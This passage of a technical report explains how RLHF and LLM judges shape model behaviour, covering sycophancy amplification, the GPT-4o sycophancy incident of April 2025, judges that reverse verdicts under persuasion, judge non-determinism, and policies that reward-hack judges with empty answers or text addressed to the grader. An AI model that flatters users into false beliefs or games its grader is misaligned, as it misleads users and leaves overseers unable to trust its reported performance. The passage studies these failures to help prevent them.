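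Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such data produce a biased reward model. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Only comparisons between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it can push the rewards of the two groups apart. For each such pair, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, endorsements earn more on average exactly when the mean of

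ln(p / (1 − p))

over these pairs is positive.

This differs from counting wins because a few strong rejections can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the endorsement is outrageous. The nine pairs contribute about 0.2 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the mean is about −0.28 and corrections earn more reward on average.

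Annotators may favor an answer that endorses a false belief because they want to be polite or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, has by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. But over all claims, the gap is larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were instructed to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is true.

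### How optimization amplifies the preference

With a KL penalty, the policy that earns the most reward net of the penalty has a simple form:

best policy ∝ starting policy × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a larger value means stronger optimization.)

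If all endorsements of a false belief earn the same reward, and all corrections earn the same lower reward, only the gap between them matters:

new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Suppose the starting policy wrongly agrees 30% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more than correction, and β is 0.25. The old odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The factor is e², or 7.39, and multiplying the two gives new odds of 3.17. The policy now wrongly agrees 3.17 / 4.17, or about 76%, of the time. Other values give very different results:

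| Wrong agreement before | Extra reward for agreeing | β | Wrong agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 96% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |

Halving the penalty takes the policy from 76% to 96%. A policy that initially almost never agrees wrongly stays fairly safe, because optimization has few wrong agreements to reinforce. In the last row, the reward is higher for correcting the user, and optimization nearly eliminates wrong agreement.

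Real rewards vary within each group, so the average of e^(reward / β) replaces the single reward. High scores dominate that average when β is small. For example, if nine endorsements in ten earn 0, the tenth, a very persuasive one, earns 2, and every correction earns 0.5, then endorsements earn less on average, 0.2 against 0.5. With β at 2, wrong agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 28%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 50%, because the persuasive endorsement dominates the average for endorsements. A reward model can therefore pass a test of average scores and still make a strongly optimized policy more sycophantic.

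Best-of-N works similarly. It multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. If endorsements are overrepresented near the top, increasing N makes them more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with the user by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Because the model was told which position to take, these answers may differ from what a policy would produce without such instructions.

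The second part of the test used a policy's own samples. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophantic answers more frequent on questions where endorsements had scored higher on average, and less frequent on the rest. Over the whole set, a policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The results support the predicted direction, but the formula's exact percentages describe an ideal end point that a finite training run may never reach. The formula applies only loosely to GRPO because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

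### When a rubric rewards agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest that replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model-based oversight could avoid the annotators' bias. But an LLM judge can introduce a similar bias through its grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that AI assistants express in real conversations and searched for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic answers. The selection included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A judge that turns "be supportive" into grading criteria may take points off for a necessary correction.

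They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressing ones. The effect is modest, even though the researchers had searched for troublesome values, and they tested only one small model. Randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Careless wording in a rubric can therefore increase sycophancy, but mentioning kindness doesn't necessarily do so.

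### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out an update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they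 weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A weighted sum shows how this can happen. The numbers here are invented, as OpenAI disclosed no weights. Suppose the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer 0.4 below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 above. With all the weight on the primary signal, the gap is −0.4. With equal weights, it is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, so the total now favors the sycophantic answer even though neither signal has changed. For a policy that starts at 30% sycophantic answers and a β of 0.25, the formula gives 8% in the first case and 39% in the second.

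OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem for several reasons:

- The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

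OpenAI decided that the positive data outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because its metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between two answers. An agreeable model scores well on these for much the same reason that it scored well on the new training signal.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

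OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar across 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, without any further training.

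### Penalizing agreement, and the link with length

If the reward overpays agreement, one can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing wrong agreement:

penalty = β × ln(average e^(reward / β) of endorsements / the same average for corrections)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the 30% example, the penalty is 0.25 × ln(e²) = 0.5, which equals the extra reward for agreeing, so the policy stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one.

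They proved this mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. Applying it requires a program to detect when the user's belief is false and when an answer endorses that belief. Users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by leaving out an objection. Such a detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

A length penalty might also affect how often a model agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues (May 2026) analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Answers that sided with the poster anyway were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. Telling someone they behaved badly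 probably takes more explanation than reassuring them.

At about four characters per token, the difference in length is around 30 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues used a length penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens in their GRPO experiment, which would favor the typical endorsement by about 1.2 points. But the policy's sycophancy did not change significantly as the penalty increased. The link between agreement and length is also specific to the format. When the researchers separately asked the models for a bare verdict, they found no reliable link between that verdict and the length of the open-ended answer. The evidence so far shows how a length penalty could encourage agreement, but does not show that this has happened.

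### Judges that retract under pressure

Measuring how readily an LLM judge drops its verdict requires a different test, because the pressure comes after the judgment. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, recorded the verdicts of nine frontier models on tasks such as classifying unsafe content and recognizing AI-written text. It then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. Some challenges were scripted, and others came from a second LLM that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. For ratings from 1 to 5, only a shift of at least two points counted as a change.

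| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Ratings changed after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claim of expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

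A separate tally by task gives higher rates for the adaptive persuader, 62% to 91%, possibly because three models played that role and a success by any of them counted. The invented consensus contained no evidence about the item, but it changed more verdicts on the first turn than a counterargument did.

Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges went from right to wrong, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. The scripted figures are less bad than they look, because a judge that is right on 60% of the items and reverses verdicts at random will also make 60% of its reversals for the worse. The judge may therefore have treated these challenges as informative when they were only noise. The persuader's 70% suggests a more harmful effect, since a capable model can build a convincing case for a wrong label.

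*Jagged Judges* deliberately selected borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, while the persuader was just as successful. A judge's stability without pressure is also a poor guide to its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge when the researchers repeated or trivially altered the question, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it reversed 44% under sustained pressure.

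Whether a model agrees with a challenge also depends on how the challenge is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models endorse a counterargument more often when a user makes it in a follow-up turn than when both positions appear side by side for evaluation. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did, even when the casual feedback gave no justification.

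Most judges used as rewards see each answer once and never receive a reply, so these rates don't carry over directly to training. They matter more when a judge takes part in a conversation, such as an appeal against its decision. For such cases, Kim and Khashabi's result suggests giving a fresh copy of the judge both positions in a single prompt, without identifying one as its own earlier verdict. A policy can also try to influence a one-shot judge by praising itself inside the answer, and the effect depends on whether the judge treats that praise as evidence.

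### What a symbolic checker changes

A symbolic checker's verdict does not depend on the user's opinion. If the solution is 42 and the user insists on 41, answering 41 earns 0 and answering 42 earns 1, so the gap in the formula is −1. If the model wrongly agrees 30% of the time at the start and β is 0.25, the best policy wrongly agrees less than 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues point out that a checker that gave more reward for agreeing with a false belief would be faulty, whereas a reward model with the same bias may be reproducing its annotators' preferences accurately.

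This pressure against sycophancy exists only if the training prompts include users' mistaken claims. Training on bare mathematics problems teaches the policy to solve them, and may make it more confident in its own answers, but does not reward it for rejecting a user's mistake. Developers could create the pressure by adding false suggestions to some of the prompts, without changing the checker.

*Jagged Judges* offers some indirect evidence on reasoning models, which developers often train with RLVR. Of the nine judges, the three that ran with step-by-step reasoning (Grok 4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) best withstood pressure, keeping 79% to 81% of their verdicts on average, while the other six kept 42% to 70%. Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept 65%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because reasoning was a setting at the time of use, the models come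 from different companies, and any of the nine may have had RLVR training. A proper test would train one copy of a model with a reward model and another with a checker, then give both the same mistaken users.

A checker cannot judge answers to much of what people ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed separate labels for claims that are contested, that rest on values or faith, or that concern a personal experience nobody else can confirm. There is also no stored solution to check against when a user asks whether a business plan is promising, a poem is good or they were right to quarrel with a friend. Nor could a checker have judged the responses in which the updated GPT-4o encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. If developers train on such requests, the reward still has to come from people, a reward model or an LLM judge. A model trained with a checker on mathematics can therefore still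 learn to flatter from the rest of its training.

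## Non-determinism: when the same answer gets different verdicts

An LLM judge can change its verdict even when nobody disputes it. Given the same answer and instructions twice, it may pass the answer once and then fail it, or score it 6 and then 8. Reward models are more consistent because they compute a single number instead of generating text.

Researchers measure a judge's non-determinism by repeating a judgment many times, but some also change the input between repeats, for instance by swapping the order of two answers. Separating random variation from sensitivity to the input matters in training, because a policy can exploit a reliable preference for one phrasing but not a random fluctuation.

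### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source of non-determinism. A judge writes its verdict token by token, and at each step it gives every possible token a score. The software picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "pass" scores 1 higher than "fail" and no other token is plausible. The judge writes "pass" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. A judge that reasons before its verdict has more chances to diverge, because one different early word can lead to a different argument.

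The order of the answers can also change a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order produced an inconsistent verdict on 25% of the pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Each judge saw each order only once, so these figures include some sampling noise. In the paper's wider tests, inconsistency roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model instead of six models of different strength. That is a bad sign for reinforcement learning, where every answer in a group comes from the same policy. Judges that score one answer at a time avoid the order problem, but wording can still affect their scores.

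Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, 2026) separated sensitivity to wording from randomness. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, layout or order but keeping the content. Three judges scored every version and five exact repeats of each original from 1 to 10 at temperature zero.

Gemini 3 Flash gave exact repeats the same score every time, but its scores for the reworded versions varied, with a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points. For one plan, discussing the travelers in a different order moved the score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores varied even on exact repeats, in some groups about as much as on reworded versions.

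Each answer in a GRPO group is worded differently, so Gemini's sensitivity to wording would look like noise in any single group. But if plans that discuss the most demanding traveler first consistently scored higher, training would favor that order, even with Gemini's temperature set to zero.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero a judge should write the same text every time, yet DeepSeek's scores changed. The best-known explanation of such changes is Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He and others at the AI company published in September 2025. They traced most of the problem to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together:

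1. The server combines the judge's prompt with whatever requests other users have sent at that moment. The size of this batch rises and falls with traffic.
2. Running the model involves adding up long lists of numbers. To keep the chip busy, the software splits each list into chunks, adds up each chunk and combines the subtotals. How it splits a list depends on the batch size.
3. Computers round their results, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.
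4. The judge's scores for the next token therefore differ slightly between batch sizes. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one can come out on top.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the judge's reasoning can take another course and end in another verdict.

A model's calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which users can't control. An older explanation for non-determinism is that the parallel threads of a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines considers this incomplete, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets a bit-for-bit identical result.

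*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. This suggests that a judge that writes only a one-word verdict is less likely to vary between runs than one that reasons at length.

The fix is to split each list the same way for every batch size. When the company rewrote the three affected operations (matrix multiplication, attention and a normalization step) this way, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fixed split is not the fastest one for every batch, so it reduces speed. In the company's first version, the slowdown was 61.5%.

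A faster version appeared the same month in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a test that mixed prompts of different lengths into random batches, 50 trials of one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

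The SGLang version also works at temperatures above zero. It generates the random numbers for sampling from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text. Developers can use this if they run their own judge, but if they rent one through an online service, they depend on the provider to offer it.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight judges evaluate the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. One of their tests used 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a judge reads two models' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. They measured how well the runs agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

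alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when one verdict is very common. A judge that ignores the content and accepts 95% of items at random would give the same verdict in two runs on an average of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items.

| Judge | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC |
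|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a Qwen model | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

SummaC asks whether a summary is consistent with its source. All six values fall below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

Low alphas can make verdicts seem to change more often than they do. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. If the other 38.7% were all two-to-one splits, one in three verdicts on those comparisons differed from the majority, and the overall flip rate was about 13% (38.7% / 3). Any three-way splits would make it higher.

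Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar rate with a different design. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Most pairs got the same verdict nearly every time, while eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20% with each judge. The highest flip rate was 56%, meaning that the most common verdict on that pair came up in only 44% of the trials, which was possible because the judges could declare a tie.

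Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs of good answers, so the average would probably be lower on pairs with an obvious winner. Twenty-nine pairs are also too few to show reliably which kinds of task are worst.

A bigger problem is that the experiment shuffled the order of the answers between trials, even though Yagubyan defines consistency as getting the same verdict with the order held fixed. A judge that always picked the first answer would have no randomness, yet each answer would win about half of the shuffled trials, so the verdicts would look random. The reported preference for the first position doesn't settle how large this effect is, because the paper uses "response A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini.

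At temperature zero, the mean flip rate over ten trials per pair fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical effects on OpenAI's servers, but order effects could explain much of the 7.9%, because the trials shuffled the order of the answers. All of GPT-4.1-mini's flips came from seven pairs, which had an average flip rate of about 33%, and one pair reached 50%. A judge that decided purely by position would have an average flip rate of about 38% over ten shuffled trials. Testing this explanation would require repeating the trials separately for each order.

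A much larger study kept the input fixed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting any data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. The analysis then divided the variance of the scores among its sources:

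| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between essay topics | 60.2% | 121 |
| Some judges are stricter overall | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judges disagree about particular essays | 14.3% | 59 |
| The same judge rereads the same essay | 7.8% | 43 |
| Some judges are stricter on particular topics | 1.0% | 16 |

Repeating a judgment changed the score less than switching judges did. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. But if one judge scores a whole GRPO group, its strictness cancels out, leaving only its random errors and its biases for or against particular answers.

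Turning off sampling by setting the temperature to zero made one judge fully repeatable, but others kept up to 62% of their variation between rereadings. The remaining variation fits the batch effect, though Sunkavalli used a hosted service and could not test for it directly.

### What random errors do to a GRPO update

Random errors can put an answer on the wrong side of the group mean, so that GRPO moves its probability in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often this happens, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve:

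P(correct sign) = Φ(d / (σ × √(1 − 1/G)))

d is the true distance between the answer's reward and the group mean, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each score, and G is the group size. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. The square root accounts for the fact that the noise on an answer's score also shifts the group mean, which cancels a little of that noise when the mean is subtracted. With eight answers, the square root is 0.935.

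| True distance from the mean, divided by σ | Chance of the correct sign in a group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 98% |

The true distances shrink as the policy's answers become more alike, so more of the updates then point the wrong way.

Zheng and colleagues consider their percentages optimistic, partly because real judges also have systematic biases, most answers lie closer to the mean than the typical case they calculate, and errors can be correlated. However, correlation can also help, because an error that raises every score in the group equally would cancel out.

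If the judge's errors average zero for every answer, the expected difference between an answer's reward and the group mean equals the true difference, so wrong signs are less harmful than they sound.

Such noise still slows learning, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Noise increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the part of the advantage that reflects quality. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the true rewards, that part falls to about 1/√2, or 71%, of its size without noise.

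Pass-or-fail verdicts work similarly. If a judge reverses 13.6% of its verdicts regardless of the answer, right answers earn 0.864 on average and wrong ones 0.136. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.728, but right answers still earn more. If the judge instead accepts confident wrong answers more often than hesitant ones, the policy learns to sound confident. Noise is also more dangerous in best-of-N, which uses each verdict once and often picks an answer whose score has a large positive random error.

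There is little direct evidence from training. Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion total parameters to plan group trips, using GRPO and four rewards. Their own reward scores each traveler's satisfaction separately and combines the scores with preset weights. Plans from the policy trained on this reward scored 7.07 on a measure of how well they served the group, compared with 6.50 for the policy trained on a judge's overall score and 6.17 for the model before reinforcement learning.

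Lower noise is only one possible reason for the improvement, because the new reward also relies on facts checked with software tools. A steadier reward doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, and results from a reward based on a fixed scoring rubric cast some doubt on the noise explanation. For plans with eight travelers, the variance of the rubric scores across reworded versions was about half that of the judge's overall score (0.82 against 1.57), but the policy trained on the rubric did slightly worse, scoring 6.31.

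### What averaging removes and what it leaves

A developer can reduce random error by averaging several judgments of the same answer. If the errors are independent, the mean of M judgments has a standard deviation of σ / √M.

If two answers differ in true quality by 0.5 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, because each score has its own independent error. The worse answer scores higher when the error in its favor exceeds 0.5, or 0.35 standard deviations, which happens 36% of the time. Averaging four judgments per answer reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.71, and the worse answer then wins 24% of the time. With 16 judgments, it wins 8% of the time.

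Now suppose the judge also adds 0.7 to the worse answer because it is longer. The worse answer then leads by 0.2 on average:

| Judgments averaged per answer | Wrong ranking, noise only | Wrong ranking, noise plus a bias of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 56% |
| 4 | 24% | 61% |
| 16 | 8% | 71% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 87% |

Averaging repeated judgments brings the score closer to the judge's long-run average, which matches the true quality if the judge is unbiased. If a bias makes that average higher for the worse answer, each extra judgment makes the wrong ranking more likely.

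The essay study shows how soon this limit can be reached. For two essays on the same topic scored by one judge, the judge's strictness cancels. What remains for each essay is a variance of 3,471 from the judge's particular opinion and 1,877 from rereading. Sixteen readings cut the second figure to 117, but the total falls only from 5,348 to 3,588, or by a third. (Part of the remaining variance may be justified disagreement, since the analysis compares each judge with the other judges and not with the truth.)

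Sunkavalli also predicted that repeated scoring would make judges about as accurate as people. But in three of four sets of English essays that two trained raters had marked, the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between the two raters. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated scoring makes a judge's estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

Some judges give almost the same score every time but are still inaccurate, so averaging repeated scores would help little. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5 7B on 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average score of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, even though the raters agreed closely with one another. The answers came from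 a very weak model, so the correlations may differ for answers from better models.

Where random error is substantial, averaging does help. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a single run, the majority vote of three runs and a run without sampling. Accuracy here is the mean of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
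|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the losses are no larger than the normal variation between single runs. A more cautious reading is that a judge without sampling is about as accurate as a single run with sampling, but makes the same errors each time.

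Close cases need many more votes. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials on average, but 50 were not enough for the 15 least stable pairs. If a judge prefers one answer 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes picks the other answer in one case out of four.

For training, the average of a judge's repeated verdicts is usually a better reward than the majority vote. If a judge passes an answer in 60% of readings, the average is about 0.6, which preserves the judge's uncertainty. A majority vote over many readings gives the same answer a reward of 1.

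Judging each answer four times takes as many judge calls as judging four times as many answers once, and those extra answers could cover new prompts. Since unbiased noise averages out over a long GRPO run, repeated judgments are probably most useful when generating an answer takes far more compute than judging it, or when a developer will store the verdict as a preference label and train on it many times.

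### What stays random with a symbolic checker

Replacing the judge with a symbolic checker removes the judge's randomness from the reward, but the policy still samples its answers. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers (0.9⁸) contain no correct answer, and the policy learns nothing from them. Another 38% contain exactly one. Chance therefore partly determines which problems the policy learns from at a given step, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

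Numerical differences also affect the update. Developers usually generate answers with a fast inference program such as SGLang and calculate updates with separate training software. Both programs use the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The answers then come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. As LMSYS points out, this can unintentionally turn on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current answers, into off-policy training.

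Thinking Machines found that this mismatch can make training unstable. Importance weighting, which adjusts each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, stabilized the run. Making the two programs' calculations match exactly also stabilized it, and reduced the KL divergence between the sampling and trained policies to zero.

LMSYS obtained identical curves from two separate GRPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model by using its deterministic mode and making similar changes to the training software. This reproducibility makes it easier to tell whether a change to the reward made a difference. But results can still vary with the seed, so testing a new reward properly requires several seeds.

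Some checkers can also give the same answer different verdicts. Suppose a test suite stops any program after two seconds, and a correct program needs 1.9 seconds on an idle machine. On a busy machine, the program will sometimes fail. Other tests depend on the clock, a network connection or the order in which threads finish. Programmers call tests with inconsistent results flaky. Developers can find many of them by running a known correct solution repeatedly, and then remove the tests that it sometimes fails.

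Time limits are harder to fix because they fail slow correct programs more often than fast ones. Slow programs therefore get a lower average reward, and the policy gradually learns to write faster code. Where speed isn't part of the task, a generous limit, or a limit on instructions executed instead of seconds, weakens this effect.

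## What a policy learns when a judge is its only reward

Researchers usually measure length bias, sycophancy and non-determinism on a fixed set of answers. In training, the policy writes the answers, and an odd kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts can go from rare to dominant within a few dozen steps. A second reward that measures something else might keep such answers from spreading, but little does when the judge is the only reward. Whether they spread depends on the policy as much as on the judge, because a policy can only be rewarded for answers it writes.

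### Judges that accept empty answers

A model-based verifier has an easier task than most LLM judges because it only checks whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. Developers use one where a fixed rule would reject correct answers written in an unexpected form.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run with such a verifier that collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting.

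They then submitted ten answers without content, such as lone punctuation marks and opening phrases, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Models trained as verifiers mostly did better than general-purpose ones, but one accepted a blank answer on 67% of the high-school mathematics problems in the MATH dataset.

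Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, but neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote helped reliably.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A judge may accept a certain kind of empty answer every time and still be safe from it if the policy never produces one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

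exposure = answers per step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a training step has 256 answers, 3% of them use a particular exploit, and the judge accepts that exploit 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.60, or about 4.6 rewarded exploits per step. A second exploit appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 2.3. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second exploit, although the policy initially collects about twice as many rewards from the first.

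Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which pattern a policy exploits first. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, had to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 kinds of bad answer from earlier research, including gibberish, bare claims of correctness and text addressed to the grader.

The starting policy almost never wrote any of these. Among 174,760 of its answers, only 19 fitted one of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns:

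1. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set, and the shares rotated over three versions so that every pattern had each share once. Together the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on this set and sampled 4,000 answers for each level of difficulty, to see how often it now produced each pattern.
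3. They submitted a typical example of each pattern to the judge as the answer to 471 problems, and recorded how often the judge accepted it.
4. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, each with eight answers to 32 problems. The judge supplied the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct, without affecting the training.

A pattern counted as exploited once two consecutive evaluations showed a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of outputs that had the pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong.

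The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Three of them were controls without planted patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and Lyu and colleagues compared the pattern that the policy exploited first with three predictions:

| Prediction | Correct in |
|---|---|
| The pattern with the highest exposure | 12 of 12 runs |
| The pattern that the judge accepts most often | 6 of 12 runs |
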